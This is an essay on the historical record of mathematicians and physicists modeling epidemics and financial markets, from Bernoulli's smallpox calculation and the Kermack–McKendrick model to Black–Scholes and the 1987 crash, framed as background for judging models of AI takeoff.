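# Physicists and mathematical modelers in epidemiology, economics and finance, and what their record suggests about models of AI takeoff

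## What outside modelers bring and how their record can be judged

People trained in mathematics or physics have long modeled epidemics, markets and economies, subjects mostly outside their training. Their record runs from a 1760 calculation about smallpox to the COVID-19 forecasts of the 2020s. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy et al., 2026), a manifesto by 22 researchers in this tradition, names among the tradition's ancestors Adolphe Quetelet, an astronomer who described regularities in births, marriages and crime, and Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who modeled arms races. In the 1990s many physicists began studying financial data, under the name econophysics. Quantitative models of AI takeoff, a period in which AI capability accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI, are harder to judge than these earlier models because there is so little comparable past data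 to check them against.

A physicist might publish a model of an epidemic in progress that has three equations, reproduces last month's case counts, and puts the peak in the second week of March. An epidemiologist might object that the model leaves out something everybody in her field knows about. A health minister who cannot check the equations then has to decide whether to believe the date. The same question arises when a model predicts a market crash. Neither the physicist's reputation in physics nor the epidemiologist's irritation settles it. Earlier cases can help, provided that one reads them all in the same way.

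### Outsiders and specialists

An outside modeler, or outsider, models a field's subject using general mathematical training, without training or experience in that field. A specialist, or insider, has trained in the field or worked in it for a long time.

Outside modelers can become insiders. Bouchaud (2026) writes *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* as a statistical physicist, but the essay lists his affiliation as CFM, a Paris investment firm. After decades of work on price data, he may still count as an outsider to economics, but hardly to the statistics of price changes.

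*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018), a philosophical essay, defines expertise in a way that suits such careers. A field is a set of questions, sometimes a very narrow one, and an expert is someone who at a given time has both enough of the field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. The same person can therefore be a specialist on one question and an outsider on the next. Experts in this sense can still be wrong. Ballantyne points out that Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

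### Kinds of model

Bouchaud (2022), in *Econophysics*, sorts the models physicists have brought to economics into phenomenological, metaphorical and realistic. A phenomenological model describes an observation in concise mathematics without necessarily explaining where it comes from. Bouchaud's example is Louis Bachelier's idea, from 1900, of describing share prices as Brownian motion. The price moves in random steps, and the formula contains nothing about who buys or why.

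A metaphorical model contains a mechanism but is not meant to describe reality precisely. In the Ising model of magnetism, each atom on a grid points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors, and below a certain temperature most of the atoms end up pointing the same way. Similarly, in Thomas Schelling's model of housing, the population can end up completely segregated even though each person would be content in a mixed neighborhood.

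Realistic models, which Bouchaud equates with agent-based models, simulate individual firms and households and calculate the economy's totals from what they do, much as physicists derive the behavior of a gas from its atoms. Some of these simulated economies go through booms and crises without an outside shock. Bouchaud admits that the lines between the kinds of model are blurred, and that a phenomenological or metaphorical model is sometimes only a first step toward a realistic one.

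For forecasting, the simpler distinction between phenomenological and mechanistic models often matters more. A phenomenological model, such as a fitted curve, describes the shape of the data, while a mechanistic model has equations that represent the process producing it. Suppose a city of one million people reports 100 new cases in the first week, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. A curve that doubles every week fits these numbers perfectly but predicts 1.6 million new cases in the fifteenth week, more than the city's population. A mechanistic model in which new infections depend on how many people are still susceptible fits about as well, so three weeks of data cannot distinguish the two models, but its curve later bends downward as susceptible people become scarce.

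A mechanistic model can still be wrong, because it may represent the wrong process or leave out domain mechanisms, the causal processes that people in the field know about and that change the outcome. Schelling's model has one mechanism, a mild preference for similar neighbors. Real segregation, as Kertész and colleagues note, also reflects discrimination, zoning, wealth, violence and policy. The model shows that strong segregation can arise without strong prejudice, which surprised people. It does not show that any particular city became segregated that way, and a metaphorical model like this cannot serve as a history or a forecast.

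Agent-based models can lead to a different mistake. They have so many adjustable parameters that, as Kertész and colleagues acknowledge, many combinations can reproduce the same facts about a market, so a good match may reveal little about what caused them.

### Power laws, universality, R0 and reflexivity

Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a size x falls as x to the power minus alpha, where alpha is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 3, doubling the threshold divides the frequency by 2³, or 8. If a share moves by more than 5% on one day in 100, it moves by more than 10% on one day in 800 and by more than 20% on one day in 6,400. Under the normal (Gaussian) curve, the frequency falls far faster. It drops by a factor of about 700 between two and four standard deviations, and by a factor of about 50 billion between four and eight. A distribution in which extreme events are far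 more common than under the normal curve has a fat tail.

These exponents are easy to misread because some authors fit the probability density, the height of the curve at x, while others fit the chance of exceeding x, which gives an exponent smaller by one. Bouchaud plots daily changes in share prices and in two related kinds of market data and finds that the density falls with an exponent of about 3.5. The tail exponent is therefore about 2.5, so doubling the threshold divides the frequency of changes that exceed it by a little under six.

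Universality is the claim that a regularity keeps the same numerical exponent whatever the details of the system. A tail exponent of 3 for Tokyo shares, cotton prices and the dollar alike would be an example. The idea comes from physics, where materials as different as fluids and magnets share exponents near a critical point. Physicists can explain why with a method called the renormalization group, which averages over larger and larger blocks of the material and shows which details drop out. Bouchaud says that this background made it natural to look for universality in markets, but models of buyers and sellers generally lack such a derivation. He also says that a pattern without a characteristic scale could come from a nearby critical point, growth by random percentages, or a mixture of different processes. An exponent alone is not enough to identify which of these produced the pattern.

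The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If R0 is 3, one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27. If it is 0.8, a hundred cases lead to 80, then 64, and the outbreak ends after about 500 cases in all. The epidemic threshold is therefore an R0 of 1, below which an infection dies out.

Reflexivity means that people respond to a model, forecast or threat and so change the thing being modeled. Suppose each case of a disease would infect three others (an R0 of 3), and a grim forecast frightens people into cutting their contacts by 70 percent. Each case then infects 0.9 others on average, so the epidemic fades and the forecast looks wrong, although its arithmetic was right. Similarly, traders who believe a forecast of a crash may sell and so bring the crash forward. Planets do not react to forecasts, which is one reason success in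 astronomy is weak evidence of success with markets.

### Trespassers and templates

Ballantyne's essay on epistemic trespassing is the standard reference for distrust of outsiders. He defines epistemic trespassers as people with expertise in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack it. His leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and colds. Much of the essay concerns less flagrant cases, which arise from what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. How an epidemic will develop is such a question, because answering it takes knowledge of the virus, mathematics and human behavior.

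According to Ballantyne, experts who notice that they have trespassed on another field should lower their confidence unless they have a defense. He examines three. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as with astrology, but outsiders are quick to call a field worthless and seldom know enough to judge. The second is that the outsiders' own evidence settles the matter, but then it is hard to explain why the debate goes on. The third, which a physicist would probably choose, is that their skills carry over to the other field.

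Ballantyne turns to psychology experiments on whether skills transfer to new problems. In a 1908 experiment, repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. In other experiments, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and about three quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing one does in such problems. Some published curve fits seem to make the same mistake.

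Ballantyne concludes that a record of good judgment in the new field, or prior knowledge that the two fields share the same "deep" structure, would justify some confidence, but that trespassers usually have neither. He recommends that they acquire the missing expertise or work with someone who has it. He does not object to outsiders who only investigate a question or who make conditional claims. A model is a conditional claim, such as "if the infection spreads at this rate and nobody changes behavior, then the peak comes in March." A physicist who publicly predicts a March peak without stating those conditions is trespassing.

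Some critics find this too strict. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they add that trespassers must know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. It also reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields, which overlooks the room he leaves for investigation. The question about boundaries is still a good one, because the specialists already inside a field are the people best placed to draw them.

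Philosophers of science who study how models travel start from more encouraging cases. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023), in *Model templates*, describe a model template as a mathematical structure joined to a general idea of the kind of thing it describes, such as competition or synchronization. The Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists know as a model of predators and prey, draw partly on mechanics, physical chemistry and demography, and later researchers have applied them to the spread of technologies. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose work started this discussion, argues that scientists reuse equations because only some are easy enough to work with, and science would be far harder if every phenomenon needed its own. Knuuttila and Loettgers argue that modelers who seem to import a tool from another discipline are often using one that belongs to no discipline in particular. Their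 examples include the Kuramoto model of synchronized oscillators. If they are right, a mathematician who knows synchronization well brings relevant knowledge to a new field that studies it.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Knuuttila and Loettgers report conditions that other philosophers have set for transferring a model successfully. Someone must build a "landing zone" in the new field, or the model needs "re-sanctioning" there, which means a fresh justification on the new field's own terms. Ballantyne's demand for shared deep structure is much the same requirement. The camps disagree about how often outsiders meet it, and settling that requires counting cases.

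### Four questions

To compare a smallpox table with a model of AI takeoff, one has to put the same questions to both:

1. Was the result new to the field?
2. Did it hold out of sample, on data that the modeler had not used to build the model?
3. Did specialists adopt it?
4. Which mechanism, already known to specialists, was missing?

Novelty needs checking because an outsider can be right without adding anything new. Bouchaud, for example, speaks of the "discovery (or rediscovery)" of fat tails in prices. Out-of-sample tests matter because it is easy to fit old data well, and Kertész and colleagues ask for more such testing in their own field. Reflexivity makes these tests hard to apply. A forecast that assumed no change in behavior should be compared with what happens when nobody changes behavior, but often there is no such case to observe.

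Adoption is a weaker guide to a model's quality than it seems, because specialists may use poor models and ignore sound ones. Brownian motion is the most widely used model of prices in financial mathematics, partly because it is easy to use, but by Bouchaud's account it fails completely to capture the fat tails of prices. Bouchaud also blames economists' attachment to their own theories for the poor reception of econophysics, though he is hardly a neutral witness. Every model leaves out nearly everything, so a list of missing mechanisms doesn't show that a model is wrong. An omission counts against a model only if adding the mechanism changes the result.

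These cases don't give a success rate for outside modelers, because nobody has drawn a random sample. Ballantyne's examples of trespassers are notorious failures, and philosophers who study computational templates write about equations that became famous because they worked. Both leave out the many outside models that have been forgotten. Noichl (2023), in *How localized are computational templates?*, warns that the well-known transfers of templates between fields might turn out to be "rare episodes". The paper tries to get a broader sample by comparing the formulas in 383,961 preprints, but these leave out chemistry and most of the social sciences.

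An outsider's mistake means little until we know how specialists did on the same question at the same date. In 2003 Robert Lucas, who had won the Nobel prize in economics eight years earlier, claimed that the central problem of preventing depressions had been solved. After the crash of 2008 Jean-Claude Trichet, then head of the European Central Bank, said that policymakers had felt "abandoned by conventional tools". Lucas argued in 2009 that economic theory itself implies that nobody can predict such events. If so, no outsider could have been expected to foresee the crisis, and one who did may have been lucky. Bouchaud uses this episode to criticize economists, and the criticism is fair, but it does not show that physicists would have done better. The network models he cites as helping to understand the crisis came after it, in 2012 and 2015.

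## The first epidemic models, 1760–1927

The record begins with smallpox, which killed about one person in thirteen in eighteenth-century Europe. Doctors could inoculate healthy people by putting matter from a patient's sore into their skin, which usually caused a mild case followed by lifelong immunity. Some inoculated people died, and Europeans argued for decades about whether the protection was worth the risk.

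Physicians did the first calculations. James Jurin, a mathematically trained doctor and secretary of the Royal Society, collected colleagues' reports from 1721 onward. He put the risk of death at about 1 in 50 after inoculation and 1 in 7 or 8 after natural smallpox (Tröhler 2020, *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies*). That favored inoculation, but someone who refused it might not catch smallpox until forty, or ever, so Jurin's figures did not show how many years of life inoculation would add.

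Daniel Bernoulli answered that question in 1760. People now remember him for his work on fluids, but he was less of an outsider to medicine than that suggests. He had a medical degree, with a dissertation on the mechanics of breathing (Dietz and Heesterbeek, *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, 2002), and was professor of anatomy and botany at Basel before he became professor of physics.

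### Bernoulli's smallpox calculation

Bernoulli started from a table by the astronomer Edmund Halley, which gave the number of people in Breslau still alive at each age. The table covered deaths from all causes, and Bernoulli had no records of the ages at which people caught smallpox or died of it. He therefore assumed that each year smallpox infects one in eight of the people who have not yet had it, and that it kills one in eight of those it infects, whatever their age.

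He then needed the number of people at each age who had never had smallpox. This number shrinks as people catch the disease and as they die of other causes. Bernoulli wrote a differential equation for it and solved it. If P people are still alive at age x, the number s who have not had smallpox is

s = 8P / (7e^(x/8) + 1)

Of 1,300 newborns, 661 are alive at age ten, and Bernoulli's formula gives 208 who have not had smallpox. About 24 of them catch it in the next year, and 3 of those die. Bernoulli then recalculated the population with each year's smallpox deaths removed, leaving only the other causes of death. Without smallpox, 644 of the 1,300 reach age 25 instead of 565, and life expectancy at birth rises from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

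Inoculation itself was dangerous, so Bernoulli repeated the calculation assuming that it killed 1 person in 200, which he considered the very worst case. Life expectancy was still 29 years 7 months. He also calculated that inoculating newborns would lengthen the average life as long as it killed fewer than about 100 in 943, or a little over one in ten. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) gives his full argument in English translation, with a commentary by the biomathematician Sally Blower.

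### D'Alembert's objection

The mathematician Jean Le Rond d'Alembert attacked the memoir before the Paris Academy of Sciences in November 1760. In Tröhler's account, he argued that an average gain of a couple of years of life, at some unknown time in the future, would not tempt a person to risk dying now. Bernoulli was calculating what was good for the state, but a mother deciding about her child was in a different position.

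By Bernoulli's figures, someone who has never had smallpox has a yearly risk of 1/8 times 1/8, or 1 in 64, of catching it and dying. A 1 in 200 risk from inoculation equals about four months of that risk. For roughly the first four months, inoculated people are more likely to have died than those who refused, and after that, less likely. D'Alembert was right that the two risks differ in timing, but a person would have to care very little about anything beyond the next few months to refuse on that ground alone.

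D'Alembert's deeper complaint was about averages. In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1768), he denied that a certain loss of one écu is equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000 écus. He would rather have had an even chance of 1,000 écus than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a million, although the average winnings are the same. He also distinguished the mean length of life from the age by which half a generation has died. In Bernoulli's tables, inoculation without risk adds about three years to the mean, but it moves the age by which half have died from 11 years 5 months to 24 years 3 months. The calculation cannot determine which of these describes the benefit.

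The interests of the state and the individual conflict most sharply at Bernoulli's break-even point, where inoculation would kill 100 in 943 newborns. He wrote that society would gain even then, because the deaths would fall on children "useless to the State" and more people would reach adulthood. Bernoulli dismissed d'Alembert's criticisms as ridiculous and attributed them partly to jealousy. Philosophers still use the dispute, and *Modeling public policy decisions* (Colombo and Cevolani, 2023) starts from it to discuss cost-benefit analysis.

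D'Alembert also doubted that the risks of catching smallpox and of dying from it were the same at every age. Trembley agreed in *Recherches sur la mortalité de la petite vérole* (1796). D'Alembert had proposed a method that needed only the number of smallpox deaths at each age and no theory of infection. But Trembley knew of nobody who had applied it, and mathematicians kept working with Bernoulli's elegant formula.

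Later data showed that both risks vary with age. In figures from Verona, the share of patients who died was lowest at around age 15, and in The Hague the risk of infection seems to have peaked at around 7. But the general formula that Dietz and Heesterbeek derived for the gain in life expectancy depends on averages of these risks, so errors at particular ages matter only if they shift the averages. Bernoulli had expected such corrections to change little.

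Bernoulli's more important omission was transmission. His model keeps the risk of catching smallpox at one in eight however many people are immune, but in reality each immune person also protects others. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox can no longer persist once about 80 percent of newborns are immune, so people who refuse inoculation benefit too. Bernoulli considered only the case in which everybody is inoculated, where the omission matters little, but it would have misled him about partial coverage, which is what governments usually achieve.

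Blower notes in her commentary that the memoir's influence on policy is unclear. English doctors had been inoculating widely since about 1750, before Bernoulli wrote it.

### Ross and the mosquito threshold

The next important modeler, Ronald Ross, was a specialist. He was a physician in the Indian Medical Service who showed in the 1890s that mosquitoes transmit malaria, and he won a Nobel Prize for it in 1902. He then campaigned for killing mosquitoes. Many of his medical colleagues doubted that this could work, because some mosquitoes would always survive and new ones would always fly in. A disappointing trial at Mian Mir, a military station near Lahore, strengthened their doubts.

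Ross, who was largely self-taught in mathematics, replied with a model. He published its best-known form in 1911, in the second edition of *The Prevention of Malaria*. Malaria has to pass from a person to a mosquito and then to another person, and both steps become rarer when there are fewer mosquitoes per person.

Suppose that each mosquito bites someone every four days, that a malaria patient stays infectious for 100 days, and that 4 percent of bites on a patient infect the mosquito. With M mosquitoes per person, a patient receives 25M bites and infects M mosquitoes. If each of these lives for ten more days, it bites 2.5 people, and if a fifth of those bites transmit the parasite, it infects half a person. One patient therefore infects M/2 others. With ten mosquitoes per person, each case causes five more and malaria persists. With fewer than two per person, each case causes less than one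 more, and malaria dies out even though many mosquitoes remain. Starting from ten per person, a campaign has to kill a little over 80 percent of the mosquitoes to eliminate malaria.

The numbers here are invented, but the threshold does not depend on them. It was a new result, and it directly answered the objection of the doctors, who had reasoned verbally that fewer mosquitoes would mean only somewhat less malaria, or the same amount.

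Ross's equations left out the time the parasite needs to mature inside the mosquito, which affects how best to get below the threshold. Maturing takes roughly ten days or more, and most mosquitoes die before then. If 90 percent survive each day, about 35 percent live through ten days, but if 80 percent survive each day, only about 11 percent do. In the 1950s George Macdonald, a malaria specialist, added this delay to the model. The threshold remained, but he showed that shortening the lives of adult mosquitoes reduces transmission far more than an equal effort against their larvae, which Ross's campaigns had concentrated on.

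### The Kermack–McKendrick model

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick worked at the laboratory of the Royal College of Physicians in Edinburgh. Kermack, a chemist who had also studied mathematics, had lost his sight in a laboratory accident in 1924. McKendrick was a physician who had served in India and knew Ross. In 1927 they published a theory of why epidemics end while many people are still uninfected. One explanation at the time was that the germ grows weaker, which John Brownlee, a physician and statistician, had inferred from the shape of epidemic curves.

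Their general model lets infectiousness change during an illness. The simple version, which became the standard one, divides the population into three groups. Let s be the share of people who are susceptible, i the share who are infected and infectious, and r the share who have recovered or died and can no longer catch or transmit the disease. An infected person has β contacts a day that would transmit the infection to a susceptible person, but only a fraction s of these contacts are with susceptible people. Infected people recover or die at a rate γ per day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. This gives three equations:

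ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The first equation describes susceptible people becoming infected. In the second, the infected group grows with new infections and shrinks as people recover or die. The third describes those recoveries and deaths.

**The threshold.** When everyone else is susceptible, one case infects an average of β people a day for 1/γ days, so the basic reproduction number R0 is β/γ. The second equation then becomes di/dt = γi(R0·s − 1). Infections increase only while the susceptible share s is greater than 1/R0, which is 40 percent if R0 is 2.5. In that case, an outbreak cannot grow if at least 60 percent of people are already immune. This immune share, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold.

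An R0 of 2.5 is realistic for a respiratory virus. Most early estimates for COVID-19 lay between 2 and 3, according to *The math behind epidemics* (Hill, 2020). Hill also warns that a germ's R0 varies with the population, since the same infection can spread faster in a crowded, malnourished population than in a healthy one.

**The final size.** Dividing the first equation by the third removes time and the number of people currently infected, and leaves ds/dr = −R0·s. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the solution is s = e^(−R0·r). When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected. The share z who have had the disease is then equal to r, and the share who escaped it is 1 − z. Therefore

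z = 1 − e^(−R0·z)

The equation can't be solved for z with simple algebra, but starting with a guess and substituting repeatedly works. For an R0 of 2.5, putting 0.9 into the right-hand side gives 0.895, putting that in gives 0.893, and further rounds barely change the result. About 89 percent of people eventually catch the disease.

The epidemic goes far past the threshold because 23 percent of the whole population are still infected when the share who have caught the disease reaches 60 percent. Each of them now infects fewer than one other person on average, but there are so many of them that another 29 percent catch the disease before it dies out.

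Kermack and McKendrick had shown that an epidemic can end while some people are still susceptible, even if the germ never weakens. This made Brownlee's explanation unnecessary, though it did not prove that germs never weaken. The 89 percent figure also depends on assumptions that any doctor could question, since some people have far more contacts than others and frightened people stay at home.

### The Bombay plague

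To compare their theory with data, Kermack and McKendrick plotted weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. They drew a curve through them using an approximate solution of their equations, in which t is the time in weeks:

deaths per week = 890 sech²(0.2t − 3.4)

This is a symmetrical hump that peaks at 890 deaths in week 17 and adds up to 8,900 deaths. The data follow it closely, but the formula has only three adjustable numbers, which set the height, width and date of the peak. Many processes that rise and fall once would produce a similar hump.

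The curve looks much less convincing as a description of people infecting one another. It initially grows at a rate of 0.4 per week. If a case of plague lasts about a week, R0 is 1.4, and the model predicts that about half of the susceptible people catch the disease. The 8,900 deaths then imply only about 20,000 susceptible people at the start, in a city of more than 700,000.

Nicolas Bacaër, a French mathematician, reexamined the Bombay data in 2012 in the *Journal of Mathematical Biology* and found that the model's constant rates lead to unrealistic values. Bubonic plague in Bombay was mainly a disease of rats, and fleas carried it to people. Reports from the time show that it returned every year from 1897 until at least 1911, with a strong seasonal pattern. Bacaër built a model with rats, fleas, humans and a seasonal rate of transmission. In the simple model, the 1906 epidemic ended because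 susceptible hosts had become scarce, but Bacaër attributed its end largely to the season.

Kermack and McKendrick wrote that they were treating human plague as a reflection of plague in rats, and assuming so many fleas that the disease spread as if by direct contact. They admitted that none of their assumptions was strictly true and told readers not to draw conclusions about the constants. Their chart became much better known than this warning, and according to Bacaër it is the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology.

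Even a perfect fit to one season's deaths cannot show whether an epidemic ended because it ran out of susceptible rats or because the weather became unfavorable for fleas. Deaths from other years can help distinguish the two explanations, and those deaths were on record two decades before Kermack and McKendrick drew their curve.

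## Random walks, option pricing and the quants, 1900–2008

Stock exchanges produce long, detailed price records, which have attracted mathematicians since the nineteenth century. But because traders use the models, it is hard to keep the models from affecting the prices they describe.

### Bachelier and Osborne

In 1900 Louis Bachelier, a student of the mathematician Henri Poincaré, submitted a thesis to the Sorbonne on the prices of French bonds and of options on them. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price (the strike) by a certain date. A put option gives the right to sell. Many people regarded options as gambling. Britain banned them in 1734 and France in 1806, though traders widely ignored both bans.

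Bachelier assumed that the price moves at random in every interval, however short, and that the ups and downs balance on average. Price changes then follow the normal curve, and their typical size grows with the square root of time. A bond that typically moves 1 franc in a day moves about 2 francs in four days and 10 francs in a hundred days.

Jules Regnault, a Paris broker's assistant, had already published the square-root rule in 1863. Bachelier added a full probability model and a way of pricing options at their average payoff. Under his formula, an option whose strike equals today's price is worth about 0.4 times the typical price move over its life. According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), Bachelier's predictions fitted the observed prices reasonably well. Mathematicians were less interested. Paul Lévy, the leading French probability theorist, commented privately,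 "Too much on finance!", and Bachelier did not become a full professor until he was 57.

In 1959 M. F. M. Osborne, a physicist and astronomer at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, published a random-walk model of share prices whose steps are percentage changes. In this model, a $10 share and a $100 share are equally likely to rise by 5 percent, and neither can fall below zero, although prices in Bachelier's model could. The economist Paul Samuelson independently made the same correction, because shareholders cannot lose more than they paid. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) credits Osborne with the empirical argument for the model and Samuelson with the theoretical one. *From constant to rough* (2023) notes that Samuelson acknowledged Osborne's independent work.

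Economists also offered a reason for the randomness. If people knew that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and their buying would raise the price right away. Only news can then move the price, and news is unpredictable by definition. This idea became known as the efficient market hypothesis.

### The hedging argument

In the 1960s several economists tried to use the random walk to price options, but their formulas needed numbers that nobody could measure. The formula of Case Sprenkle, a graduate student at Yale, needed the expected growth of the share price and a measure of investors' attitude to risk. He tried to estimate both from market prices but could not. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that needed neither.

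Suppose a share costs $100 and a trader sells a one-year call option on it with a strike of $100. The trader first calculates the option's delta, which is how much its price moves when the share moves by $1. Here delta is about 54 cents, so the trader buys 0.54 of a share. If the share rises by $1, the trader loses 54 cents on the option and gains 54 cents on the share. If it falls by $1, the reverse happens, so small moves in either direction cancel out.

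The option still loses value as its expiry approaches, which benefits the seller. But delta changes as the share price moves, so the hedge is never exact, and the seller loses a little on any sizable move, up or down. If the share follows Osborne's random walk with constant volatility, and the seller keeps adjusting the hedge, these small losses add up to a predictable total. The position then has no risk, so it must earn the same interest as a riskless loan. Otherwise people could borrow money and make a certain profit.

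Let V be the value of the option, S the share price, t the time, r the riskless interest rate and σ the volatility, which is the typical size of a year's percentage move. The argument gives the Black–Scholes equation:

∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0

The first term is the effect of time, the second is the effect of the changing delta, and the last two account for interest. The share's expected growth does not appear, because the hedge cancels the effect of the share going up or down. Two people who agree on the volatility must therefore agree on the option's price, even if they disagree about whether the share will rise.

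For a call with strike K and T years to run, the solution is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

where N(x) is the chance that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. Take a share price and strike of $100, a volatility of 20 percent, one year and zero interest. Then d₁ is 0.1 and d₂ is −0.1, so N(d₁) is 0.5398 and N(d₂) is 0.4602. The call is worth 100 × (0.5398 − 0.4602), or about $7.97.

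Bachelier's formula, with a typical yearly move of $20, gives a price of $7.98. Schachermayer and Teichmann (2007), in *How close are the option pricing formulas of Bachelier and Black-Merton-Scholes?*, found similarly close agreement between the two formulas on Bachelier's own data. But they stress that Bachelier had no theory of hedging, so he could not tell a seller how to remove the risk.

The hedge depends on the share moving in small steps. With a volatility of 20 percent, the share typically moves by about $1.26 in a day. The hedged seller gains about 1.6 cents a day from the passage of time and loses about the same amount on a move of that size. If the share falls by $20 before the seller can adjust, the seller loses $10.80 on the shares and gains back only $6.78 on the option. The net loss that day is $4.02, half the price the seller received for the option. Bouchaud argues more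 generally that fat tails, which Benoît Mandelbrot had found in price data by 1963, make large hedging errors inevitable.

### Outsiders and specialists behind the formula

Black's Harvard doctorate was in what amounted to artificial intelligence, and he learned finance from Jack Treynor, a colleague at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. He derived the option-pricing equation but spent many days failing to solve it. MacKenzie notes in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) that physicists would have recognized it as a version of the heat equation. Black then worked with Scholes, who had trained in finance at Chicago. They took Sprenkle's formula, replaced the share's expected growth with the riskless interest rate, and checked that the result satisfied the equation.

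Their first derivation relied on the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which investors earn extra returns only for risks they cannot spread over many shares. Robert Merton, who had left applied mathematics for economics, disliked that theory and replaced it with the argument from continuous hedging. Black never entirely accepted the change, because even tiny trading costs make continuous hedging impossible.

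Edward Thorp, a mathematician famous for beating casinos at blackjack, had nearly the same formula in 1967, before Black and Scholes published theirs. He and the economist Sheen Kassouf were already using the hedge to trade warrants, a kind of call option. But Thorp had guessed that he should use the riskless rate, and he told MacKenzie that this was "guesswork not proof". The idea that a hedged position can earn only the riskless rate would also have contradicted his experience, since he and Kassouf regularly earned much more. Economists' theory about what competition does to profits later turned the formula into a general method.

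### Chicago prices move toward the formula

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a 2003 study by Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, examined how the Black–Scholes formula affected prices there. Prices fitted the formula poorly at first, but by the late 1970s the differences were too small to matter economically.

Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices. Traders used these and similar aids to find options that were expensive or cheap relative to others on the same share, then sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which pushed prices toward the formula. The main test of how well the formula fits market prices uses implied volatility, the volatility at which the formula gives an option's market price. Under the formula, all options on the same share with the same expiry should have the same implied volatility, and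 this trading brought their implied volatilities closer together.

The market's rules changed too. Black and Scholes had assumed that traders could borrow freely and trade without costs. This was far from true in 1973, when U.S. rules limited how much anyone could borrow to buy shares. Regulators later let options dealers borrow all the money for their hedges if the hedges stayed close to the ratio the formula gave, so the formula helped make one of its own assumptions true. The theory also made options more respectable. The exchange's lawyer recalled that after Black–Scholes he never again heard the word "gambling" applied to options.

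MacKenzie calls this kind of influence performativity. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for statements such as "I apologize", which perform an act rather than describe one. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that performativity can be too easy to show, because markets consist of what people do, so any theory they use is in some sense part of the market. A narrower and more interesting claim is that using a theory makes the market more like the theory.

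Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, tested that claim against nineteenth-century option prices. Options were expensive then, with implied volatility far above the volatility that shares actually showed. The gap has since shrunk a great deal, but Mixon credits the market's growth more to the new exchanges than to the formula. A central market with competing dealers could have lowered prices without the formula. This explains the general level of prices better than it explains why options with different strikes came to imply the same volatility, and MacKenzie and Millo's case is strongest on that second point.

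### Portfolio insurance and the volatility smile

Pension funds in the 1980s wanted protection against a fall in share prices, but nobody sold put options that were large and long-dated enough. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, offered to imitate a put by trading according to the formula's hedge, a method called portfolio insurance. In the one-year example above, a fund that insures 100 shares at $100 holds 54 of them and keeps the rest in cash. As the price falls to $80, delta falls to 0.15, so the fund has to sell 39 shares, leaving it with 15.

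The formula assumes that a trader's own orders don't move the price. That is reasonable for one fund, but by October 1987 funds had insured shares worth some $60 billion or more in this way. On October 19 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent, and futures on the S&P 500 index, where the insurers did most of their selling, fell 29 percent. The official Brady report estimated that portfolio insurers sold futures equal to about $4 billion of shares that day, more than 40 percent of the futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that the fall in futures had a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ under the formula's random walk.

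The exchange that traded these futures nearly failed overnight. That evening, traders who had lost money owed those who had gained about twenty times the usual $120 million. The next morning $400 million was still unpaid, and the exchange's bank agreed to cover it three minutes before the scheduled opening.

Counterperformativity, in MacKenzie and Bamford's paper of that name, occurs when using a model creates events that contradict it. Portfolio insurance fits that description because it needs prices to move smoothly, and its widespread use helped make them jump. It was not the only cause of the October 1987 crash. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that most fell further that month than the American one, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice.

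After the crash, options that pay out in a large fall became more expensive relative to the formula's prices. Suppose a one-year put with a strike of $80 on our $100 share is worth $1.19 at a volatility of 20 percent. If it sells for $3.01, its implied volatility is 28 percent. Implied volatility plotted against the strike now forms a curve, known as the volatility smile, instead of a flat line. For share indexes, the curve mostly slopes downward as the strike rises.

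Traders had seen traces of it before 1987. O'Reilly's *Smile*, a practitioner's account, says they noticed higher prices for options on extreme events and attributed them to supply and demand. Bouchaud finds smiles in Bachelier's data from 1900. The decade before the crash, when the formula fitted well, may therefore be the unusual period. That supports MacKenzie's view that traders were making it fit, since a formula that was simply correct should have kept working. The economist Stephen Ross wrote in 1987 that option pricing was the most successful theory in economics, judged by how well it explained the data.

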